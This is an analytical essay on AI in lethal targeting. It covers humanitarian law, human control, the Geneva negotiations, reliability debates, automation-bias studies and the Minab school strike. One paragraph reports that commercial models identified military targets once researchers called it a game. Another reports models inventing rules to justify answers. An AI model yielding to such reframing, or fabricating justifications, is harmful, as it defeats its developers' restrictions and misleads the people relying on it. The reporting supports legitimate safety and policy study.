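Under the second rule, proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both sides of that comparison change with the situation. Destroying a radar an hour before an air raid may bring a large military advantage, but a much smaller one if the air force has just cancelled the raid. A model could identify the radar perfectly without having any data about the raid.

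The third rule requires precautions in attack. Commanders must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. That last duty continues after the order to attack, so it is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall.

The ICRC holds that people must make all these judgments. With an autonomous weapon, they can make them only before activation, because no one intervenes afterwards. So the commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and time it is active. A commander can plausibly do this for a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for warships for an hour, but nobody could do it for one that spends a day over a city looking for trucks. Much of this argument depends on the ICRC's position that an attack legally begins at activation,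 and lawyers disagree about when it begins.

The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if a commander sends a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Releasing the example drone among 9,900 civilian objects, with permission to attack whatever it flagged, would presumably be indiscriminate too. But every weapon makes some errors, and the ICRC asks only for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects. Neither the ICRC nor Directive 3000.09 gives an acceptable error rate.

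The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that a model can't read a situation well enough to apply these rules, is empirical and may become less true as models improve. Scholz and Galliott, who propose a program for recognising surrender, already assume that some cases are clear enough for software. The second claim is that the law places the duty on people, whether or not a model would do better.

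The second claim would hold however much the models improved, but it doesn't show that civilians are safer. If a model made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers did, a rule requiring human judgment could lead to more deaths. Supporters of the rule would then need a different reason for it, such as the ICRC's view that delegating decisions about life and death to machines is wrong in itself. In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general warned, in a joint statement quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line".

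In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC also disputes that new technology has made war more humane, citing the devastation in recent high-technology conflicts. This is weak evidence about the weapons themselves, because how armies chose to fight could explain the damage just as well.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners usually express the demand as "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. They chose the word "meaningful" because a person can be formally in charge and still control very little, like an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target. In comments on an early UN draft, Article 36 (2024) therefore said that a weapon should count as autonomous if it needs only "nominal human input" after activation.

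A person needs enough knowledge to control a weapon meaningfully. In the ICRC's account, this includes how the sensors work, what fits the target profile, what the weapon is likely to do in the place where it is used, and how weather, malfunction or enemy deception could mislead it. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of control. The person also needs time to examine the evidence and look for more, must be able to refuse or stop the attack, and must answer for the result.

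The gunship crew that destroyed the hospital in Kunduz could have held their fire, but they didn't know that the building was a hospital. Supporters of meaningful control can fairly reply that the crew lacked one of the conditions for such control. But this reply could excuse any failure if people decide afterwards that whoever made the mistake can't have had meaningful control. The conditions have to be fixed before the attack for anyone to be able to assess them as a safeguard. Experiments are then needed to test whether people who meet those conditions catch a model's errors.

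Critics object that nobody has defined "meaningful" human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) answers that the substance matters more than the term, and urges states to ban systems that inherently lack such control, whatever they call it. The laws of war also depend on words like "feasible" and "excessive", which armies manage to apply. That defence is reasonable, but armies tend to interpret such words in their own favour. The numerical limits are more useful here because an inspector can test whether a weapon shuts down after 30 minutes, but would struggle to establish whether an officer thought hard about a target.

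The ICRC's proposal doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so it can also meet the objection that human control is impossible at machine speed. A ship might sink if its crew had to approve every shot its defensive gun fired at incoming missiles. A person can instead exercise control earlier, by deciding when to switch the gun on, which way it may fire and what it may fire at. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, records that the chair of the UN negotiations asked states whether they accepted this indirect kind of control.

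Deciding in advance works well for a ship in open water, but it offers little protection when a fast swarm of drones is over a town, because the situation can change between activation and attack. The ICRC says the army shouldn't use the swarm in that case, and that speed is no excuse for skipping a precaution. If a slower weapon is feasible and would let someone stop the attack, the law may require the commander to choose it.

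The weak point is the word "feasible", because the laws of war let commanders take military considerations into account when they decide what is feasible. A commander facing a swarm of enemy drones could argue that waiting for a human decision would have lost the battle, and would sometimes be right. The argument is much less convincing for a strike on a building, which could be carried out the next day.

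### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these proposals for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. One of its protocols banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts negotiated over a draft called the "rolling text". The December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) contains parts of the ICRC's approach in weaker form.

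| Subject | ICRC proposal | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban on weapons whose effects users can't understand, predict and explain | Ban on use if users can't anticipate and limit the effects as existing law requires |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No explicit ban; states should restrict use to "military objects" |
| Place | Only where no civilians are present | States should set a defined perimeter and minimise likely harm to civilians |
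| Time, area and number of attacks | Binding limits on each | States should limit or otherwise restrict the scale of the operation |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and timely deactivation, or self-destruction where supervision isn't feasible | States should ensure timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

"Should" is weaker than "must", and the draft's outright bans mostly apply existing law to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also objected that negotiators had dropped a line calling for effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". That line came closest to addressing unreliable models directly. The draft does call for states to test the weapons in realistic simulations and to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

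The final version, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, replaced "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". According to an automatic transcript of the session from the United Nations, Turkey said for the record that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. This suggests that states could agree on the phrase partly because each could interpret it in its own way. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

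The chair also explained which weapons the text covers. A weapon set to find and attack any tank in an area counts as autonomous, but one sent against a particular formation that officers have already identified apparently may not. The second weapon could still need a model to tell the formation's trucks from civilian trucks on the same road, so this distinction doesn't remove the risk of a wrongful attack.

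The next step was the convention's Review Conference in November. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland campaigned together for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law was enough. In September it had argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

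The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

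The new mandate also works by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. The other states could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines. Mines killed and injured far fewer people after that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left.

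## The case that no safeguard makes up for an unreliable model

Some critics think layered safeguards and human control give false comfort when a model is wrong often, or in ways nobody can foresee. Both rely on something outside the model, such as a filter, a time limit or an officer, to stop its errors from killing anyone. Engineers can't build a filter for errors they can't anticipate, and an officer who receives hundreds of false reports won't catch them all.

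These critics want to keep unreliable models out of weapons until the models improve, but they disagree about which models and which weapons. Some would ban one kind of AI from all weapons, and others would stop companies from supplying any AI for targeting. The AI company Anthropic objects only to using today's models in fully autonomous weapons.

### A ban on generative AI in weapons

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Mary Cummings argues that governments should forbid using generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon. Generative AI means models that produce text, images or other content, including language models such as Claude. Cummings is an engineering professor at George Mason University and was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots.

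The ban would apply whether or not the model runs on the weapon, so keeping it in a data centre, as OpenAI does, wouldn't exempt it. Cummings also considers the models unready for weapons "even as an assistive tool", which would seem to rule out using a language model to rank targets in Maven.

Her argument has four premises:

1. Generative models hallucinate, meaning that they make things up, and nobody can predict when.
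2. Combat produces situations that no rule or training example covers, and the models can't reason reliably about them.
3. People can't supervise the models closely enough to catch the errors in time.
4. In a weapon, one such error can kill.

If all four are true, a weapon that contains such a model will sometimes attack the wrong people, and its users won't know when to distrust it.

The evidence that hallucinations are unpredictable is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Cummings cites rates from 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing to 79% for a later OpenAI model, and a range this wide suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. In one study she cites, a model that was given documents to work from still had a hallucination rate of 27.6% when it summarised news. That matters for a platform like Maven, where the language model works largely from documents.

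Cummings distinguishes four levels of reasoning. A drone needs skill to stay level in the air, rules to photograph the right area, knowledge to make a new plan when no rule fits, and expertise to judge a situation full of unknowns. She accepts that older kinds of software and machine learning handle skills and rules well. Her example of a decision that needs expertise is the American bombing of a factory in the 1991 Gulf War. A sign outside identified it in English as a baby milk factory, but the US claimed that the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. People still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. But people made that decision without generative AI, so the case shows that such judgments are hard for anyone. To show that models are worse at them, Cummings relies on tests of GPT-4, which in one experiment produced a successful plan in only about 12% of attempts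 without substantial human help.

The premise about supervision combines two problems. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and start accepting whatever the machine proposes, and a weapon in flight may leave no time to intervene. This is convincing for a drone closing on a moving truck, but less so for an attack on a building that planners can study for a day beforehand. Cummings also treats the Pentagon's insistence on a human in the loop as an admission that AI can't be trusted, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack.

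Cummings would lift the ban if researchers learned to predict hallucinations, even without eliminating them, and developed a proper science of testing and certifying these models, with physical test ranges. She suggests that if shadows in tunnels made a vehicle's vision system hallucinate more often, brighter headlights could remove the shadows. Those headlights would be a safeguard, so she evidently thinks safeguards can work in principle, but she argues that engineers can't design one until they know what makes the errors more likely. By the same logic, a commander who knew that a drone's model failed at dusk could forbid attacks at dusk.

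The testing condition still looks far from being met. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It lists assumptions of ordinary testing that do not hold for these agents, including that a system behaves the same way each time and that old test results stay valid.

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) is more permissive about AI in weapons generally, recommending strict testing instead of a ban, though she still calls generative AI "highly unsuitable". Since weapons move too fast for people to oversee them directly, she wants "meaningful human certification", in which people test and approve the system beforehand. She rejects a general ban mainly because the same AI also runs smart-home devices and plans aircraft routes.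 This is a weak reason, because language models have plenty of civilian uses too, and states banned blinding lasers without giving up other lasers.

A better reason to treat the two kinds of AI differently is that an image recogniser does one narrow task, and testers can measure how often it fails. But Cummings also reports that vision systems in self-driving cars brake for obstacles that aren't there, and that nobody knows why. On her own evidence, generative AI isn't the only kind that makes unpredictable errors, so the boundary of her ban is less clear than it looks.

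### Weak guardrails and overloaded officers

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has led safety audits of AI systems. In remarks that the institute republished, she called the existing guardrails on generative AI "deeply lacking" and said that people easily compromise them, sometimes by accident. If companies can't protect their models in harmless uses, she very much doubts that they could do so in complex military operations.

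A test from November 2026 supports part of this case. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that researchers at Vals AI asked commercial models to identify military targets. About half did so immediately, and almost all did once the researchers said it was for a game. But the refusals that failed were restrictions on use, and the result doesn't show how often the models picked the wrong targets or whether a filter against errors would fail as easily. An officer who wants to avoid bombing a hospital has no reason to defeat a filter that warns about hospitals, unlike someone seeking help that a model refuses to give.

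Khlaaf also thinks that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation", as the AI Now Institute quotes her. A model may base its conclusion on thousands of data points, and nobody could go through them all to find a mistake. The objection is strongest against a system like Lavender, which scores people on their phone records and contacts, because no picture would settle whether a man belongs to an armed group. It is weaker where an officer can check the conclusion without retracing how the model reached it, for example by sending a drone to look at a building the model has labeled as a barracks.

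The AI Now Institute has argued for a moratorium on all military uses of AI until there is rigorous evidence that they are safe. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. It objects mainly that AI speeds up and enlarges attacks and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. A more accurate model wouldn't solve these problems and might make them worse.

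### How safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies of lowering the standard of proof for military systems. In traditional safety engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system stays below that limit in a particular use. Aviation authorities, for instance, approve each aircraft design against specific requirements.

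According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies use established safety terms without much of their original substance. They apply "safety case" to broad claims, such as that a model won't try to undermine its developers' safety measures, and offer scores on general tests as evidence that their models are fit for military work. Where society hasn't agreed on limits, the companies in effect decide how many deaths are acceptable. The complaint about general tests seems right, since a model that solves puzzles well may still misidentify trucks in a desert.

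Khlaaf and Myers West also reproduce a standard four-level engineering scale that sets definite limits on how often a safeguard may fail. At the lowest level, a safeguard fails one to ten times in every hundred times it is needed. At the highest, it fails at most once in 10,000. The officer in the drone survey who misses one false flag in ten would only just reach the lowest level. The officer and the blocking program together miss one in a hundred, which is on the border between the first and second levels. A safeguard at the highest level would let through one of the drone's false flags in about 50 such surveys.

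This scale rates safeguards, not the machines they protect people from. In the tradition that Khlaaf and Myers West want to restore, a safeguard can therefore make up for an unreliable part, but only after someone has shown how rarely the safeguard fails.

Errors can also accumulate when one model feeds another. Khlaaf and Myers West describe how Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, and warn that mistakes could pass into systems such as Lavender. Suppose one model transcribes a call, a second translates it and a third assesses the speaker. Adding layers helps when each checks the same claim, but here each model depends on the one before. If each is right nine times in ten and none can correct the others, all three are right only about 73% of the time.

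A safeguard can contain such errors too. Israel based its estimates of how many civilians an attack might affect partly on a count of nearby mobile phones, which left out phones that were switched off and children who had none.

### Anthropic's narrower claim

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more limited claim in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that without proper oversight such weapons can't match the judgment of trained troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". But he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical too. Anthropic offered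 to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but Amodei said the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

| Position | Would rule out | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Generative AI in the control or targeting of any weapon | Researchers can predict hallucinations and certify the models |
| AI Now Institute | All military uses of AI | Rigorous evidence shows that they are safe |
| Amnesty International | Supplying AI for any step of the kill chain | No end stated |
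| Anthropic | Frontier models in fully autonomous weapons | The models are reliable enough and guardrails exist |

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, agrees with Anthropic that language models aren't ready for autonomous weapons. He told Schneider so in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, and said the Pentagon wasn't trying to use them that way. But he distinguishes them from a small model trained only to recognise, say, Russian tanks. A weapon using that model could also select its own targets, but Anthropic's claim about frontier systems doesn't apply to that model.

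### Recommending a target and selecting one

Anthropic's position allows Claude to recommend targets to people. Khlaaf calls the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons "superficial" in practice. She argues that the only difference is often a person who is likely to defer to the system because of automation bias, so a model that is too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support.

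Whether Khlaaf's inference holds depends on how many of the model's errors the person misses. If the drone in the survey attacked every target it wrongly flagged without human review, there would be 198 wrongful attacks. An officer who missed one error in ten would cut that to about 20, but one who missed nine in ten would leave about 178. The inference therefore holds for the careless officer but not for the careful one, unless the software also proposes many more targets.

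So the distinction matters only to the extent that the officer can catch mistakes, and Amodei's statement gives no evidence about whether the officer can. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that in real operations supervision turns into rubber-stamping, because people have too little time and trust the machine too much.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish autonomous weapons from systems that recommend targets. An autonomous weapon can turn a false identification directly into an attack, while a recommendation does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. But they note that a single system can do both. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it attacks the selected target by itself.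 A company that allows its model to recommend targets may therefore be relying on its customer not to switch the system to automatic attack.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar (2026), a doctoral researcher in international law, would draw the line elsewhere, between systems that present information and systems that produce finished target profiles. Villar argues that officers given information can still judge for themselves who is a lawful target, but that a finished profile takes away the context they need to do so, even though they still have to approve the attack. A map of sensor reports would therefore be acceptable, while a ranked list of suspected fighters would be a problem no matter who launches the attack, though Villar doesn't call for a ban.

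Wood and colleagues similarly worry that target recommendations let people hand over a decision about who might die. In this respect, some decision-support systems are more troubling than a drone that homes in on a tank its pilot chose, which mainly raises questions of reliability. Horowitz, who defends autonomous weapons, also worries more about senior commanders trusting a dashboard like Maven too much than about the weapons themselves.

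Villar's line preserves human judgment better than Anthropic's, but it doesn't deal with false information. As Wood and colleagues acknowledge, a system that only processes intelligence can make the same mistakes as one that nominates targets. An officer could reason carefully from a false summary and still attack the wrong building.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested language models on scenarios based on military doctrine, gives some support to both Villar and Khlaaf. The models were more reliable at picking out facts in the scenario than at weighing competing values or judging proportionality. Some invented rules to justify their answers. The study concludes that using general-purpose language models for military decision support without additional controls is "premature". But the controls it recommends, a separate checking program and referral to a person, are the kind that Khlaaf distrusts.

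Anthropic's position is defensible where officers have time and evidence of their own, but not as a rule for all decision support. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Anthropic AI reportedly used in US-Israel strikes as OpenAI faces user backlash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude for target selection in the first strikes on Iran, but nobody has disclosed exactly what Claude did. If officers checked each target against fresh images, they did what Anthropic's position requires, but if they mostly approved a list, Khlaaf's objection applies almost in full.

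### Whether better models answer the objection

Much of Cummings's evidence comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. She lists mathematics among the weaknesses, but language models have since become good at it and now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Her claims about reasoning therefore need new tests before anyone relies on them.

The progress in mathematics also counts against the general idea that no safeguard can make up for an unreliable model. A model can make many mistakes on the way to a proof, but a proof-checking program checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. An unreliable model with a reliable checker can give a reliable result. Targeting has no equivalent checker, because no program can prove that a truck is carrying soldiers.

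Models have improved, but the guessing rates from Artificial Analysis show that they still hallucinate, so Cummings's demand for prediction is still justified. Khlaaf's claim that generative AI often works at "50% accuracy" is too crude, since the strongest model on the same test answers most questions correctly.

Anthropic's claim was about the models of February 2026, so it has to be reassessed for each new model. Amodei didn't say how reliable a model would have to be, so it's hard for anyone outside the company to know when the claim no longer holds.

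### Reliable for which task

Nathan Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon can be called reliable or unreliable only for a given task and a given user. A rifle that works in a forest may jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will get better results from it there than a novice would. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source is predictable, so a commander who fires it near a civilian transmitter is at fault. An autonomous drone confined to an enemy trench may need no closer supervision than artillery shells fired at the same trench.

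This reply defeats any argument that infers "no weapon may use it" from "the model hallucinates" alone. It also exposes a tension in Khlaaf's position. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that engineers must assess each system for a specific use, yet Khlaaf infers from a model's unfitness for autonomous weapons that it is unfit for recommending targets, which is a separate use. But the same standard puts the burden of proof on the armed force, so there is still a case for waiting until someone has tested the model for that use.

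Cummings's argument holds up partly because the rifle is a poor comparison for an AI model. Soldiers know that sand jams rifles. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) observes that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures can depend on context and be hard to anticipate. A commander can't keep a model away from the conditions in which it fails if nobody knows what they are. Anthropic's claim fits Wood's approach best because it already names a kind of model and a kind of use.

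### Whether the argument would condemn soldiers too

Soldiers also misidentify people, and nobody can predict exactly when. If unpredictable error were enough to rule out using a model, it would rule out using soldiers too. Horowitz argues that if a weapon is better at hitting the right target than an exhausted 18-year-old, and a person remains responsible for using it, the ethical objections aren't very persuasive. Wood adds that soldiers and combat dogs can be highly reliable even though nobody can look inside their minds either.

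Khlaaf and Myers West argue against using human performance as the standard for AI. They say AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so the strict limits for safety-critical machines should apply even when a machine replaces a person. That is a good reason to test a model separately for failures that people don't have. But the comparison with people still matters, because a family killed in their car is harmed just as much by a familiar kind of mistake as by an unfamiliar one. If a model caused fewer wrongful deaths than people did in a fair trial that included the extra attacks it made possible, a ban would need some justification other than reliability.

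Cummings's argument holds if she is asking researchers to predict which conditions make errors more likely, as the tunnel example suggests. Armies know this about soldiers, who make more mistakes when they are tired, frightened or in the dark, and officers can plan for it. If she is asking researchers to foresee each individual error, no soldier would meet her standard. Anthropic's claim doesn't have this problem because Amodei compares the weapons with trained troops, but it would no longer hold if a model outperformed those troops.

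Comparing the average error rates of soldiers and models can mislead, because copies of a model share their faults in a way that soldiers don't. A soldier who mistakes a bus for a troop carrier makes that mistake at one checkpoint. If a model has the same fault, every drone that runs it could make the mistake on the same day.

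## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

An officer who approves strikes protects people only by catching the model's errors. Psychologists have tested how often people catch such errors, though seldom with soldiers, and there are real cases from recent wars.

Under human approval, a person must consent to each attack, so no attack happens if the officer is distracted or runs out of time. Under human supervision, the system attacks unless a person stops it, so the attack goes ahead in the same circumstances. But approval loses this advantage once officers start to consent out of habit.

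### Automation bias

Automation bias, the undue trust in machines that worries Khlaaf, leads to two kinds of mistake. In errors of commission, people act on a wrong recommendation, such as one to strike a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. In errors of omission, they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, an analyst may stop checking the dates of satellite pictures because the software usually flags old ones.

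The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed errors of omission in a 1999 experiment. Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some had a computer that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. On a few occasions the computer failed to prompt them when it should have. Students with the computer then responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges, even though both groups could see the same gauges.

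People also reject machines that are right, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead. So officers can't protect civilians just by distrusting software, because distrust helps when the software proposes an attack but does harm when it warns against one.

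### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, about 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the plane. After answering, they received a recommendation that the experimenters attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

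In the experiment, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching errors. But the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and didn't train anyone, so it can't establish whether training would have this effect.

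In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3% of the rounds where it was wrong, while the public did so in 18.2%.

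An officer who did as well as the cadets would let through about 16 of the 198 false flags in the drone survey. That estimate is probably too optimistic, partly because of how Kahn and colleagues counted. They write that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets had 1,180 easy rounds in total, five each, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which suggests about 520 easy rounds with advice. The published table has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI, and so had no reason to switch, would then count as having correctly rejected bad advice, even though the same shared mistake in a real attack would mean hitting the wrong target.

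The same problem affects another of their findings, that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Many of those people may already have had the right answer.

The cadets also did better than the public in practice rounds, getting 77% right compared with 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but West Point also selects its students, so the difference may not come from military training. And the cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake.

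Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Students in one experiment and online volunteers in another played drone operators. The experimenters first showed them images of children and of the destruction after drone strikes, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial pictures with symbols marking enemies or civilians. When one of the pictures reappeared without its symbol, they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

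Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion, while the cadets had a picture and a guide. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests people resist bad advice better when they have something to check it against.

People in both experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but in Maven the yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst looks. A 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to that situation. Radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, alongside each scan. They did well when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced readers rated only about 20% of the scans correctly, and the most experienced about 45%. The participants were professionals judging the kind of image they see at work, though there were only 27 of them.

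A more accurate model can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. To illustrate with invented miss rates, suppose a new model halves the drone's false flags from 198 to 99, but the officer, seeing fewer mistakes, relaxes and misses 30% of them instead of 10%. Wrongful attacks would then rise from about 20 to about 30. An army that tested only the model would find a lower error rate and not detect the rise in deaths.

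### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg investigation that put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US military had not officially acknowledged this by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

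The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, and the watchtowers came down. The school got three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It also had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the target data, still listed the building as part of the base.

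An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

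People approved the target in the Minab school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal review process. Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets, built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Nobody has said publicly whether they asked for this at Minab. The officers who worked out the coordinates reportedly took them from the DIA's entry without checking whether it was current.

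According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. The Decoder reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but there is no public evidence that it suggested this site, which may have come straight from the old list.

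### Who or what was to blame

Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame the people who gathered and maintained the intelligence. They say analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Palantir also says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault.

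The officials who spoke to Bloomberg put part of the blame on overreliance on AI, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than the officials did.

Both accounts can be largely right. No model mistook a school for a barracks, since the entry was already out of date before Project Maven began in 2017. But if reviewers didn't check the age of the data because they thought Maven would, they made an error of omission, like the students who stopped watching their gauges. The software worked as designed, but some of its users misunderstood what it was designed to do. It remains uncertain whether those users were the ones who reviewed the school.

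Albergotti also suggests that an AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in more information than people can. That would be true of an AI that had recent images or searched the internet, but one that worked only from the target database would have repeated the error.

The reviewers had the same difficulty. Checking a proposed target against the database can catch a mistyped coordinate or a building that was never on the list. At Minab the proposal came from the database, so the two agreed. However many careful reviewers saw that entry, they would have had little reason to object, and more time to study it wouldn't have helped. They needed a source that didn't depend on the entry, such as a recent photograph.

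The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts to reverify old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

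If this is correct, the reviewers couldn't see the error, but the commanders knew there might be one. The commanders' failure was closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, since the computer gave a correct warning and they went ahead anyway. It is unclear how many targets carried a warning. If most did, obeying every warning would have meant postponing much of the opening attack. But the United States chose when to start the war, and commanders could have begun with targets that had recent data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

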